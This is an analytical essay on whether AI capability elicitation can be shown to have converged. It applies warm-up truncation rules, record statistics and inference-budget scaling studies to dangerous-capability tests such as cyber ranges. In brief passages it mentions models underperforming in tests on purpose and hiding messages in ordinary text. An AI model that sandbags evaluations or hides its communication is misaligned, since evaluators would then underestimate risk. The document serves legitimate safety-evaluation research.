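The result changes if the analyst knows how many states the chain has. Asmussen and colleagues gave an algorithm that works for any chain that has a known, finite number of states and can get from any state to any other. The algorithm uses only simulated moves and extra random numbers, and it returns a state drawn from exactly the steady-state distribution.

A two-state example shows how this is possible. Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and the time it spends in each state is exponentially distributed. We time how long the machine runs before breaking down and how long a repair takes, then choose the state that lasted longer. If the machine runs for a day on average and repairs take a third of a day on average, we choose "working" with probability 3/4, which is exactly the share of time the machine works in the long run. For larger chains, the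 algorithm makes similar comparisons between groups of states.

Knowing the number of states helps because the algorithm can run until every state has appeared. But for a chain that moves only between neighbouring states, Asmussen and colleagues estimated that the algorithm would need 4,588 steps with 16 states and about 1.7 × 10^17 with 1,024. They meant their algorithms to show the limits of what is possible and did not recommend them for everyday use.

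Other kinds of knowledge can serve the same purpose. Many simulations start afresh from time to time, for instance when a customer arrives at an empty shop, and the period between two fresh starts is called a cycle. Asmussen and colleagues showed that knowing an upper limit on cycle length is enough for exact sampling. In one of their examples, a stock of goods falls by at least one unit a day and returns to one unit when it runs out, so no cycle can last longer than a day. A weaker guarantee that very long cycles are rare is enough for an approximate answer. Either guarantee has to come from knowledge of how the system works, because a finite run can't rule out a much longer cycle.

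Glynn (2008), in *On Initial Transient Detection in the Setting of Steady-State Simulation*, dropped the requirement that a rule work uniformly well on every problem, a standard that even the central limit theorem, the basis of ordinary confidence intervals, fails. One rule that Glynn analysed picks a random moment from the run and discards everything before the simulation was first in the state it had at that moment. In a queue that started with 100 people and had a long-run average of 9, the rule lowered the average over 400 time units from 22.5 to 11.3, which is still a quarter too high. The rule can pick only states that the run has visited, so it would also miss the crowded region in the second queue above.

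The theorem concerns Markov chains and proves nothing directly about AI models, but its central construction resembles the evaluators' problem. Two models can produce the same scores under every setup the evaluators tried and differ under one they didn't try, or after further fine-tuning, when performance may jump late. The evaluators cannot tell from the scores which model they have. They would need some other reason to believe that no untried method would make a large difference, and a truncation rule doesn't provide one.

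### Programs that never settle

The chains in the theorem have a steady state, even if a rule may fail to find it. Measurements of programs running on virtual machines provide a case where there may be no steady state. Many virtual machines speed up a program by translating its most heavily used parts into machine code, and developers expect the program to run at a steady peak speed afterwards.

In *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016) tested that expectation under conditions that favoured it. They used six small, widely studied programs that do the same work every time, running them on seven virtual machines and, for comparison, as ordinary compiled code. They ran each program 30 times in each of these setups, and each run repeated the program 2,000 times. Before every run, their software rebooted the computer and waited for it to return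 to its usual temperature.

They then used changepoint analysis, which divides a series wherever its mean or variance shifts. They counted a run as steady if its last 500 repetitions contained no meaningful shift. On one of their three computers, the runs divided as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Sped up, then settled | 51.5 per cent |
| Showed no meaningful change | 20.9 per cent |
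| Settled at a slower speed than earlier in the run | 17.9 per cent |
| Never settled | 9.6 per cent |

The study's best-known figure is less encouraging. Only 30.0 to 43.5 per cent of the combinations of program and virtual machine, depending on the computer, consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. A combination failed this test if even one of its 30 runs slowed down or never settled. Most individual runs settled, but one good run did not reliably predict the next. The 17.9 per cent that settled at a slower speed also show that a run's steady level need not be its best. Barrett and colleagues looked for causes in two of the virtual machines, and found that translation into machine code and memory clean-up explained only some of the odd behaviour.

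Larger programs gave similar results. In *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software*, Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues (2022) applied an adapted version of the method to 586 performance tests from 30 Java systems, with ten fresh runs of each. They found that 10.9 per cent of the runs never reached a steady state. These runs came from 43.5 per cent of the tests, and no test failed to settle in all ten of its runs. An affected test typically failed in only one run of the ten, so an analyst who ran it two or three times could easily have missed the problem.

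Developers usually rely on their own experience to decide in advance how many early repetitions to discard, as *AI-driven Java Performance Testing* (2024) describes. Traini and colleagues found that these estimates were often far off. Automatic criteria based on when the timings become stable did significantly better, but they also gave the wrong end point for the warm-up.

Even with the changepoint method, which *A Kernel-Based Approach for Accurate Steady-State Detection in Performance Time Series* (2025) calls the state of the art, the result depends on when the recording stops. Barrett and colleagues describe their 500-repetition threshold as somewhat arbitrary. A program that changed speed at repetition 2,001 would have counted as steady in their study. A simulated queue also counts as steady if its run ends before the crowd arrives.

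## What converged elicitation means, and what the rules report about it

If an elicitation run is long enough, the scores settle, and the rule puts the cut in the right place, the evaluators have a good estimate of how often the model succeeds under the setup they used. That estimate doesn't show whether anyone else could get more out of the model. People can use the word "converged" to mean either that the scores have settled under one setup or that nobody could do better with another.

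### Three meanings of convergence

For a given model, let the method m be the prompts, scaffold and training settings together, and let b be the inference budget of one attempt. The method and budget make up the setup, and p(m, b) is the probability that an attempt under that setup succeeds. "Elicitation has converged" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
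| The success rate of one setup has settled | Later attempts all succeed with the same probability, p(m, b) | A different rate in further attempts under the same setup |
| More budget no longer helps that method | p(m, b′) ≈ p(m, b) for every b′ between b and some larger budget B | A higher rate with more tokens or turns |
| No available method would do better | p(m, b) ≈ the largest value of p(m′, b′) over every available method m′ and every budget up to B | One better prompt, tool or training run |

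Suppose a model looks for security flaws in a program. With a simple scaffold and 50,000 tokens per attempt, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and that rate holds over 500 attempts. With 500,000 tokens per attempt it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and increasing the budget to 5 million doesn't help. With a debugger and the original budget, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The first two rates had both settled, and the second had also stopped improving with more tokens, but neither was the highest the model could reach.

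Only the claim about available methods describes a ceiling, and only that claim depends on who the actor is, because one person with a laptop has fewer methods and a smaller B than a state laboratory. Evaluators can check a settled rate by repeating the same attempt, and the effect of budget by raising it. To check the ceiling, they need to try other methods and give an argument about the ones they didn't try.

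The warm-up rules concern the settled rate. They take an ordered list of scores as input, and the formula for the marginal standard error rule (MSER) has no term for a larger budget or another method.

### An average where the evaluator needs a maximum

*Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) notes that analysts normally summarise simulation output by long-run means, but warns that average behaviour alone can mislead and suggests proportions or extreme values as alternatives. The average can mislead badly in a danger test, because an attacker who can recognise a working result needs only one success. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

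Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build a mathematical model of testing around a maximum. They place dangers on a single scale, y, and assume that tests can be ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. The estimate is

ŷ = sup{y : the tests detect danger level y}

The supremum (sup) here is the highest level detected. Bova and colleagues note that a different estimator, such as the median, would lead to a different distribution. They chose the highest level because organisations that run these tests want to notice dangerous capabilities as early as possible. Results carry over from one round of testing to the next, so the estimate can rise but cannot fall, even if many later tests fail to detect that level again.

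The model also shows what a low estimate depends on. Let r(y) be the sensitivity of the tests at level y, and let y_t be the true level of danger. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the tests detect nothing above a threshold y* is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y_t

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the true level is 10. If r is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, because nobody has built good tests for the more severe dangers, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. This matches the 0.4 Bova and colleagues report for one of their scenarios. A low ŷ can therefore come from a harmless model or from insensitive tests, so evaluators need evidence other than the result to judge r.

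When success is rare, as it is in most negative capability results, MSER tends to keep early failures and delete early successes. In a long run, the rule gains only by deleting opening observations more than √2 standard deviations from the mean of the rest. If each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p is the success rate among the rest, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). An opening failure lies p below the mean, and p exceeds √2 × √(p(1 − p)) only when p is above 2/3. An opening success lies 1 − p above the mean, so the rule gains by deleting it only when p is below 1/3.

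The effect is strongest when a success comes early and only failures follow. If only the first of 100 attempts succeeds, the criterion is 0.000099 with all the data and zero without the first attempt, so the rule deletes the success and estimates a success rate of zero. The same would happen if the only success came at attempt 30, or if ten successes came before attempt 50 and none after.

At a success rate of 1 per cent, MSER would delete every success in 24 per cent of 100-attempt campaigns, because the successes all fall in the first half. Another 37 per cent contain no successes, so the rule would leave only failures in about six campaigns in ten. In most of the others, it would put the cut in the second half and require more attempts.

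Evaluators should still discard a false success, but because of what happened in that attempt, not because of where it came in the sequence.

### When testing can support an upper bound

Bova and colleagues take the usual view that a test result is a lower bound on danger. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound. The two accounts are compatible because Redwood's upper bound comes from an additional argument about who did the testing.

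In Redwood's account, developers first choose a measure of risk, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways in) a model inserts into company code each month. They then build a similar but safe task, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate to the original measure. When the danger comes from human users, a red team plays the attackers. The result is an upper bound if the red team is at least as capable as those users.

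Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all lone-wolf terrorists combined and probably be more skilled. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it too. The assessment "involves a comparison of labor and skills", which evaluators can make without a curve of scores.

A developer probably can't assemble a team that outmatches the whole machine-learning research community, so Redwood confines its argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment are fixed. Here, "stationary" refers to the conditions of use rather than the distribution of the output. When methods improve, the developer has to run the tests again. Retesting works while the model remains on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result, but it may come too late if the developer has published the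 model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Redwood separates this from the risk that a model performs worse in the test than in use, perhaps deliberately. A strong red team doesn't settle whether that is happening, because the model itself would be causing the gap.

### The argument from a warm-up rule to a ceiling

The step from a settled curve to a negative capability result needs four premises:

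1. One fixed process produced the whole record.
2. That process has a unique steady state, which it approaches from any starting point.
3. The run is long enough for the rule to reveal the steady state.
4. The success rate in the steady state equals the ceiling for the actor of concern.

If all four are true, the actor cannot beat the settled rate. In a simulation the process is already fixed, and analysts often assume that a steady state exists. Scandurra and colleagues, for example, assume that the flow becomes steady at some unknown point within the recorded data, and then look for that point. No rule can guarantee that the run is long enough in every simulation.

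The premise about the ceiling has no counterpart in simulation. The analyst wants the steady-state mean and does not have to argue that it is also the best the system could do. Decades of work on warm-up therefore provide no evidence for this premise.

Redwood's comparison of labour and skills is the best support available for treating a red team's best result as an estimate of the actor's ceiling. The estimate is reasonable if the red team had more people, money and time than the actor, and access to the same published methods. A long plateau strengthens this argument a little if a strong team tried many different ideas during it. But MSER receives only the scores, not a record of what the team tried, and a team that ran the same weak prompt 500 times could produce identical scores.

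Even a strong team can miss a model's best strategy, because models don't necessarily work the way people do. Redwood reports that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human participants. Training a model to imitate human experts might therefore make it worse. Redwood adds that for some skills, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, there may be too many possible strategies to search.

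Developers can check an elicitation method by building a model that hides a known skill and seeing whether the method recovers it. They know how good the model is because they have already observed the skill. Redwood points out that this shows only that the method can recover performance up to a level someone has seen. No one can construct the test for an ability that nobody has managed to elicit.

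The premises about the fixed process and the ceiling are also hard to satisfy together. Evaluators who keep one setup throughout have a fixed process, but little reason to think that the one method they tried is the best. Evaluators who keep changing prompts, tools and training have more reason to think their scores are near the ceiling, but those scores come from many processes. They could reply that the process is the whole search, including the people who carry it out. A steady state would then mean that the search has stopped finding improvements, and a replication would need new people who start from scratch.

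The next four records are illustrations with made-up numbers. They show what the rules would report if evaluators applied them anyway.

### A record with no successes

In the simplest record, all 100 attempts fail. Every score equals the mean wherever the cut falls, so MSER(d) is zero for every d. The rule takes the earliest minimum, d = 0, and deletes nothing. This cut lies in the first half, so the record also passes the half-run rule. Welch's curve is a flat line at zero. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0 to 0. These results would be the same if there were 20 failed attempts or 20,000.

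The record is better used to put an upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which the chance is still at least 5 per cent. That p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 attempts, the exact value is 2.95 per cent and the approximation is 3 per cent.

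Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result doesn't show that the treatment never causes the side effect. It advises reviewers to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The 3/n bound accounts only for the number of patients. In elicitation, it accounts only for the number of attempts, and thoroughness depends on the setup, so three in a hundred is a bound on p(m, b) only for the setup that failed.

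The bound can change a conclusion drastically when events are rare. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for possible markers of liver cancer among RNA features present in tumours but absent from healthy tissue. One criterion had classed 981 candidates as absent from healthy tissue. When the calculation accounted for the small number of healthy samples, the data supported absence for only 8 of the candidates. Even if healthy tissue sometimes has a rare feature, one would expect a count of zero in so few samples.

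Evaluators also have to consider how many attempts the actor will make. At the upper bound for p, n straight failures have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, so an actor who makes n attempts under the same setup has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 straight failures, the data are compatible with a 3 per cent chance of success for an actor who makes one attempt, 26 per cent for ten attempts, and 95 per cent for a hundred. Lowering the figure for ten attempts to 5 per cent would take about 584 straight failures.

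### A jump that the formula ignores

Suppose next that the first 50 attempts fail because a tool is broken. Someone repairs it, and 20 of the next 50 attempts succeed. The right cut is after attempt 50, which leaves a settled rate of 40 per cent.

With all the data, the success rate is 20 per cent, the sum of squared deviations is 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16, and the criterion is 16/100² = 0.0016. After the correct cut, the sum of squares is 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12 and the criterion is 12/50² = 0.0048, three times as high. Every cut before attempt 50 also gives a higher value than no cut. MSER therefore keeps everything and estimates the success rate at 20 per cent, half the true figure. (If the record happens to end in a string of more than five identical outcomes, the minimum moves to the start of that string, and the half-run rule sends the evaluators back for more data.)

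Large enough batches change the result. The table shows expected values for batches of five and ten, assuming each of the last 50 attempts succeeds independently with probability 0.4.

| Attempts per batch | Criterion with all data | Criterion after the cut at 50 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exactly 20 successes) | 0.0016 | 0.0048 | Keep everything |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0043 | Keep everything |
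| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0038 | Cut |

These figures are averages, and the result also depends on the order of the successes. If exactly 20 successes fall at random among the last 50 attempts, the correct cut scores better than no cut in 21 per cent of arrangements with batches of five, and in 71 per cent with batches of ten. But batches of ten leave only five points after the cut. If Hoad and colleagues' default of ignoring the last five points applies to batches, it rules out the correct cut.

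A longer record would not solve the problem. Suppose the first half of a long record contains only failures and the second half has success rate p. If each batch contains g attempts, the batch averages in the second half have variance v = p(1 − p)/g. Over the whole record, the batch averages have variance v/2 + p²/4, and there are twice as many of them. Cutting the first half therefore lowers the criterion, on average, only if v is less than p²/6, so g must exceed 6(1 − p)/p. A batch needs more than 9 attempts for p = 0.4, more than 54 for p = 0.1, and more than 594 for p = 0.01. Without batches, the success rate would have to jump from zero to more than 86 per cent.

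Abrupt steps were the easiest shape for MSER-5 in the tests on artificial data, but those steps were larger relative to the noise. Hoad and colleagues scaled their errors to the distance between the mean and the 1st or 99th percentile of the steady data, which is about 2.3 standard deviations for normally distributed noise. A jump from 0 to 40 per cent is a large improvement to an evaluator, but it is only 0.8 standard deviations of the pass/fail scores that follow it.

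Welch's procedure would do better here. If five campaigns all had the same repair at attempt 50, a moving average with w = 10 would combine 105 scores at each point. The plotted values after the repair would vary by about 5 percentage points, and a 40-point jump would be obvious.

### A slow rise that looks like a plateau

Now suppose that a fixed agent keeps notes on its earlier attempts, and that each new note helps less than the one before. Over 1,000 attempts, the probability of success at attempt i is 0.05 + 0.05 ln(i). It is 5 per cent at the first attempt, 16.5 per cent at the tenth, 28.0 per cent at the hundredth and 39.5 per cent at the thousandth, so every tenfold increase in i adds 11.5 percentage points. The formula can't hold forever, since a probability can't exceed 1, but we can't tell from the first 1,000 attempts where the rise will end.

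The expected criterion rises from about 0.000226 with all the data to 0.000229 after deleting ten attempts and 0.000255 after deleting a hundred, so MSER deletes almost nothing. MSER-5 often removes the first batch or two, because they tend to contain no successes, and keeps the other 990 or so attempts. With everything included, the estimated success rate is 34.6 per cent, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The rate at attempt 1,000 is outside that interval, and would reach 51 per cent at attempt 10,000 if the trend continued.

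Welch's plot would probably mislead as well, because analysts draw it with attempts on a linear axis. The first 100 attempts take up a tenth of the axis but contain two-thirds of the rise. Over the second half of the axis, from attempt 501 to attempt 1,000, the success rate rises by only 3.5 points. With five campaigns and w = 50, chance alone would give each plotted value a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the second half would look roughly level. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the same data would rise in a straight line.

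A test for trend gives a better chance of noticing the rise. A straight line fitted to all 1,000 attempts would climb by about 15 points, nearly three times its standard error, and the data would fail the line test that Scandurra and colleagues apply after truncation, given any reasonably small tolerance. If the analyst discards the first 500 attempts because the plot looks level after them, the fitted line climbs by only about 3.4 points with a standard error of 7.5, which gives no statistical reason to suspect a trend.

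### The best score so far

Evaluators care about the maximum, so they may prefer to plot the highest score reached up to each point. This best-so-far curve never falls, and it flattens over time even if the model and setup don't change.

Suppose each attempt gets a score on a continuous scale, such as how much faster the model has made a program, and the scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Then there is no warm-up, and each of the first i attempts is equally likely to have the highest score, so attempt i sets a new record with probability 1/i. Over 1,000 attempts, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, and the curve of the best score so far is flat between records.

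After the last record, every value on the curve is the same, so MSER is zero from that point on. The rule cuts just before the last record and passes the curve if the cut is in the first half. Since the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, this happens with probability 1/2 (very slightly more when the cut falls exactly at the halfway point). When the rule passes the curve, it also gives a standard error of zero.

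Doubling the number of attempts from n to 2n brings a new record with probability 1/2, because the highest of 2n scores is as likely to be in the second half as in the first. This probability doesn't depend on when the last record came, because record events in such a sequence are independent of one another (*Records in stochastic processes*, 2012). After 1,000 attempts, an evaluator whose last record came at attempt 10 has the same chance of a new record in the next 1,000 as one whose last record came at attempt 990.

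A record usually follows a long flat stretch. *Records in a changing world* notes that, given the time of one record, the previous record is equally likely to have come at any earlier point. If a campaign sets a new record at attempt 800, the previous one came, on average, at attempt 400. The chance of a new record stays below 5 per cent only if the actor makes no more than about 5 per cent as many further attempts as the evaluators have already made. An actor who extends a campaign from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of setting a new record.

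A new record may be a trivial improvement. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected best score rises from 99.0 after 100 attempts to 99.5 after 200. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the expected best rises by about 7 points with every doubling of attempts, without limit. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the timing of records, which depends only on how the scores rank. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out that this timing is therefore the same for every continuous distribution. To learn how much higher the scores might go, evaluators need to look at the scores themselves, especially the gaps between the highest ones.

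The calculation assumes that ties don't occur. If the score is the number of tasks solved out of 20, ties can occur, so a new record is less likely than calculated, and it is impossible after a score of 20.

### Start-up effects in a fixed setup

Warm-up rules are useful in elicitation when the setup is fixed, the scores are noisy and the evaluators want an average. The first attempts can be unrepresentative of the setup in normal use if the agent keeps a file of notes, or if its tools run faster once they have stored earlier results.

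Suppose an agent's notes start empty and reach their maximum size after 20 attempts. The evaluators run five independent campaigns of 200 attempts each, with the same settings, and score each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Scores average 30 during the first 20 attempts and 50 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 15 in each period. Averaging the five campaigns attempt by attempt reduces the standard deviation to 6.7, so the early scores are about three standard deviations below the later ones. The expected value of the MSER criterion is about 0.41 with all the data and 0.25 without the first 20 attempts, so MSER will usually cut close to attempt 20.

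The cut raises the estimated average from 48 to 50. This correction is small, but it is four times the remaining standard error of 0.5, and without it the evaluators would report a precise but wrong figure. They can use Welch's plot of the same five campaigns to check that the formula hasn't picked an odd cutoff. If they change the scaffold, they have to start the check again. The 20 deleted attempts are excluded only from the average, and a genuine success among them still counts as evidence of what the model can do.

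## Plateaus as the inference budget grows

Evaluators can give a model more tokens to find out whether a larger inference budget would raise its success rate. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2026. Some of their success-rate curves level off early, and others are still rising after tens of millions of tokens. The results also show that it is hard to establish a plateau with the number of runs evaluators usually make.

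### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran the broadest of these studies, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against physicians' criteria). The team, all from AISI, added the institute's existing data on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

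Each model made five runs at every task. A run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. In the main experiment, when the conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary so that the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The team ran the main experiment's five benchmarks twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once giving only a neutral acknowledgement. A run ended early if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. In the two cybersecurity tests, the model always learned whether it had succeeded.

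For run i, let s_i be the credited score, which is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. (For HealthBench, it is the best score of any answer.) Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The cumulative curve over N runs is

S(t) = (1/N) × [the sum of s_i over all runs with κ_i ≤ t]

Suppose one of four runs succeeds after 2 million tokens, another after 7 million, and the other two never succeed. The curve of success rate against token budget is zero up to 2 million tokens, 25 per cent from there to 7 million, and 50 per cent afterwards. It can never fall, because it averages each run's best result so far.

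To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here, the cap is the largest budget tested. Dividing the gain from one doubling by log10(2), about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase. A curve that rises from 40 to 43 per cent between 5 million and 10 million tokens has a slope of about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The team calls growth "weak" when the slope is below 1 point, a threshold it describes as a convention.

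| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap | Result at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 71 | 50 million | All ten models still rising |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 10 million | All six still rising |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 100 million | Three of five still rising |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | The two oldest models flat, later ones mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | One of six still rising without feedback, two with it |
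| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | All six flat, from within 16,000 tokens |

Measuring gains on a logarithmic scale changes how large they look. On TerminalBench, moving from the largest budget in common use, about 7.3 million tokens, to 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points on average. But that is only 37 per cent more tokens, and at the same rate a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, moving from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.27 points, or 0.99 points per tenfold increase. This is almost exactly the threshold, so it is not surprising that some models fall above it and others below.

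MSER gives equal weight to every observation after the cut-off, whereas the slope test measures only the rise at the end of the run and gives equal weight to each doubling of the budget. The slope test can therefore detect the slow logarithmic rise that MSER classifies as settled. A gain of 3.5 points over the second half of that record is a slope of 11.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. MSER would also be a poor choice for the cumulative curve itself, because neighbouring points on it are running totals of the same successes, not separate observations.

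### How many runs the slope test needs

When each run either succeeds or fails, the gain over the last doubling is the share of runs that first succeed in the second half of the budget. A slope of 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget means a gain of 0.301 points per doubling, or about three such runs in 1,000.

In the capture-the-flag tests, each model made 71 × 5 = 355 runs. One late success adds 0.28 points and gives a slope of 0.94, which counts as weak growth. Two give a slope of 1.87, which counts as still rising, so a single run can change the verdict. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs under each feedback condition, and one late success gives a slope of 5.5. Only a record with no late successes can count as flat.

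Such a record is weak evidence. Having no late successes in 60 runs is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true gain of up to 4.9 points in the last doubling, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. That is a slope of about 16 points per tenfold increase in budget, 16 times the threshold. Even in the larger capture-the-flag set, one late success is compatible with a slope of up to 4.4 points per tenfold increase.

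The test can also miss a curve that is clearly rising. Suppose 1 per cent of runs succeed late, which gives a true slope of 3.3. The test would then wrongly indicate weak growth 13 per cent of the time with 355 runs and 55 per cent of the time with 60 runs.

Evaluators would need 994 runs with no late success, 14 on each of the 71 tasks, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the slope is below 1. If one run had a late success, they would need nearly 1,600. This is expensive but possible. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so 994 runs would cost roughly $10,000 per model.

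These figures treat the runs as independent. That is reasonable for a claim about the same 12 FrontierMath problems, but not for a claim about advanced mathematics in general. Five runs at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are far beyond the model and others are easy for it. In the extreme case where all five runs at a problem always have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 12. Observing no late successes would then be compatible with a gain of 22 points in the last doubling.

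### Plateaus that come from the protocol

McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from the test protocol rather than the model. A curve can stop rising because the protocol limits turns or time, handles long conversations poorly, or gives the model too few chances to revise an answer. They also found that, of 61 sources reporting scores on these benchmarks, 42 did not report a token budget and 57 did not report a turn limit.

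Their own rule for ending repetitive runs shows how this can happen. When models received no feedback on FrontierMath, 94 per cent of runs ended because the model repeated itself. Only 6 per cent, an average of three or four of each model's 60 runs, reached the 10-million-token cap. On HealthBench, almost every run also ended because the model repeated itself. A run that stops at 2 million tokens adds a level line from there to the cap, although nobody observed what the model would have done with the other 8 million.

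A model that gave the same answer three times was probably stuck, because after each answer the software invited it to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach. But a fresh run might not get stuck in the same place. To test this, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 41.7 per cent with the long run to 60.6 per cent with the ten short ones. On FrontierMath, the average gain was under 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with the ten short runs.

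HealthBench showed the largest gain from splitting the budget, from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent, with success defined as a score above the median of 0.38. Some of this gain may be grading noise. The automatic grader's scores differed from those of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of about 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be one that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but that holds for an average, not for the best of ten. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

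Time limits can have the same effect as token limits. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. With 45 minutes per task, one agent scored 0.184, which might have looked like a lack of skill. With 180 minutes, it scored 0.541 on the same 24 tasks. The agent needed the extra time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them, because it could not judge their difficulty by reasoning alone.

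### Cybersecurity tasks beyond 10 million tokens

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence that typical budgets are too small. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private test sets on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the plateaus could shift with more data.

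The same work describes a way of choosing a budget that resembles MSER in that it picks the lowest point on a curve. Irregular's measure, cost per success, is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success need not be the one where performance stops improving. Suppose every attempt uses its whole budget, and the success rate is 10 per cent with 5 million tokens and 14 per cent with 10 million. The larger budget solves more tasks, but the number of tokens used per success rises from 50 million to about 71 million.

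*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no sign that performance on these longer attacks was levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the operator. With 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 for the same model with up to 100 million. The difference is 19 per cent of the attack for a tenfold increase in budget, far above the slope test's threshold.

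The result of a slope test also depends on what evaluators count as success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed all of The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If evaluators had counted only complete attacks and stopped at 20 million tokens, all the models would have scored zero at every budget and so passed the slope test. Counting individual steps would have shown the models making progress.

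In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The success curve for a single task may therefore often stay low, rise over a narrow range of budgets and then level off. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because different tasks rise at different budgets. This smoothness cannot support a negative capability result that depends on one very hard task, since the curve for that task may stay at zero until the budget is nearly large enough for the model to succeed.

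Human working time gives evaluators some idea of where the curve might rise. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it, across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Token use increased roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of scatter. If a task takes experts 20 hours and the budget covers only the tokens agents usually use on two-hour tasks, a flat curve at zero is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. A truncation rule lacks this kind of outside knowledge. However, AISI has checked this relationship only for cybersecurity and software, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

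AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by testing whether extra tokens still extend a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so one lucky run doesn't count. This test would be the closest thing in current practice to a convergence rule for elicitation, although it would cover only the budget. It would also have the sample-size problem described above, and requiring two successes per task would make it slower to register rare successes.

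### Mythos Preview and the second cyber range

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, the industrial control attack. AISI reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but that it could not complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck on ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial ones, so the failure was not good evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

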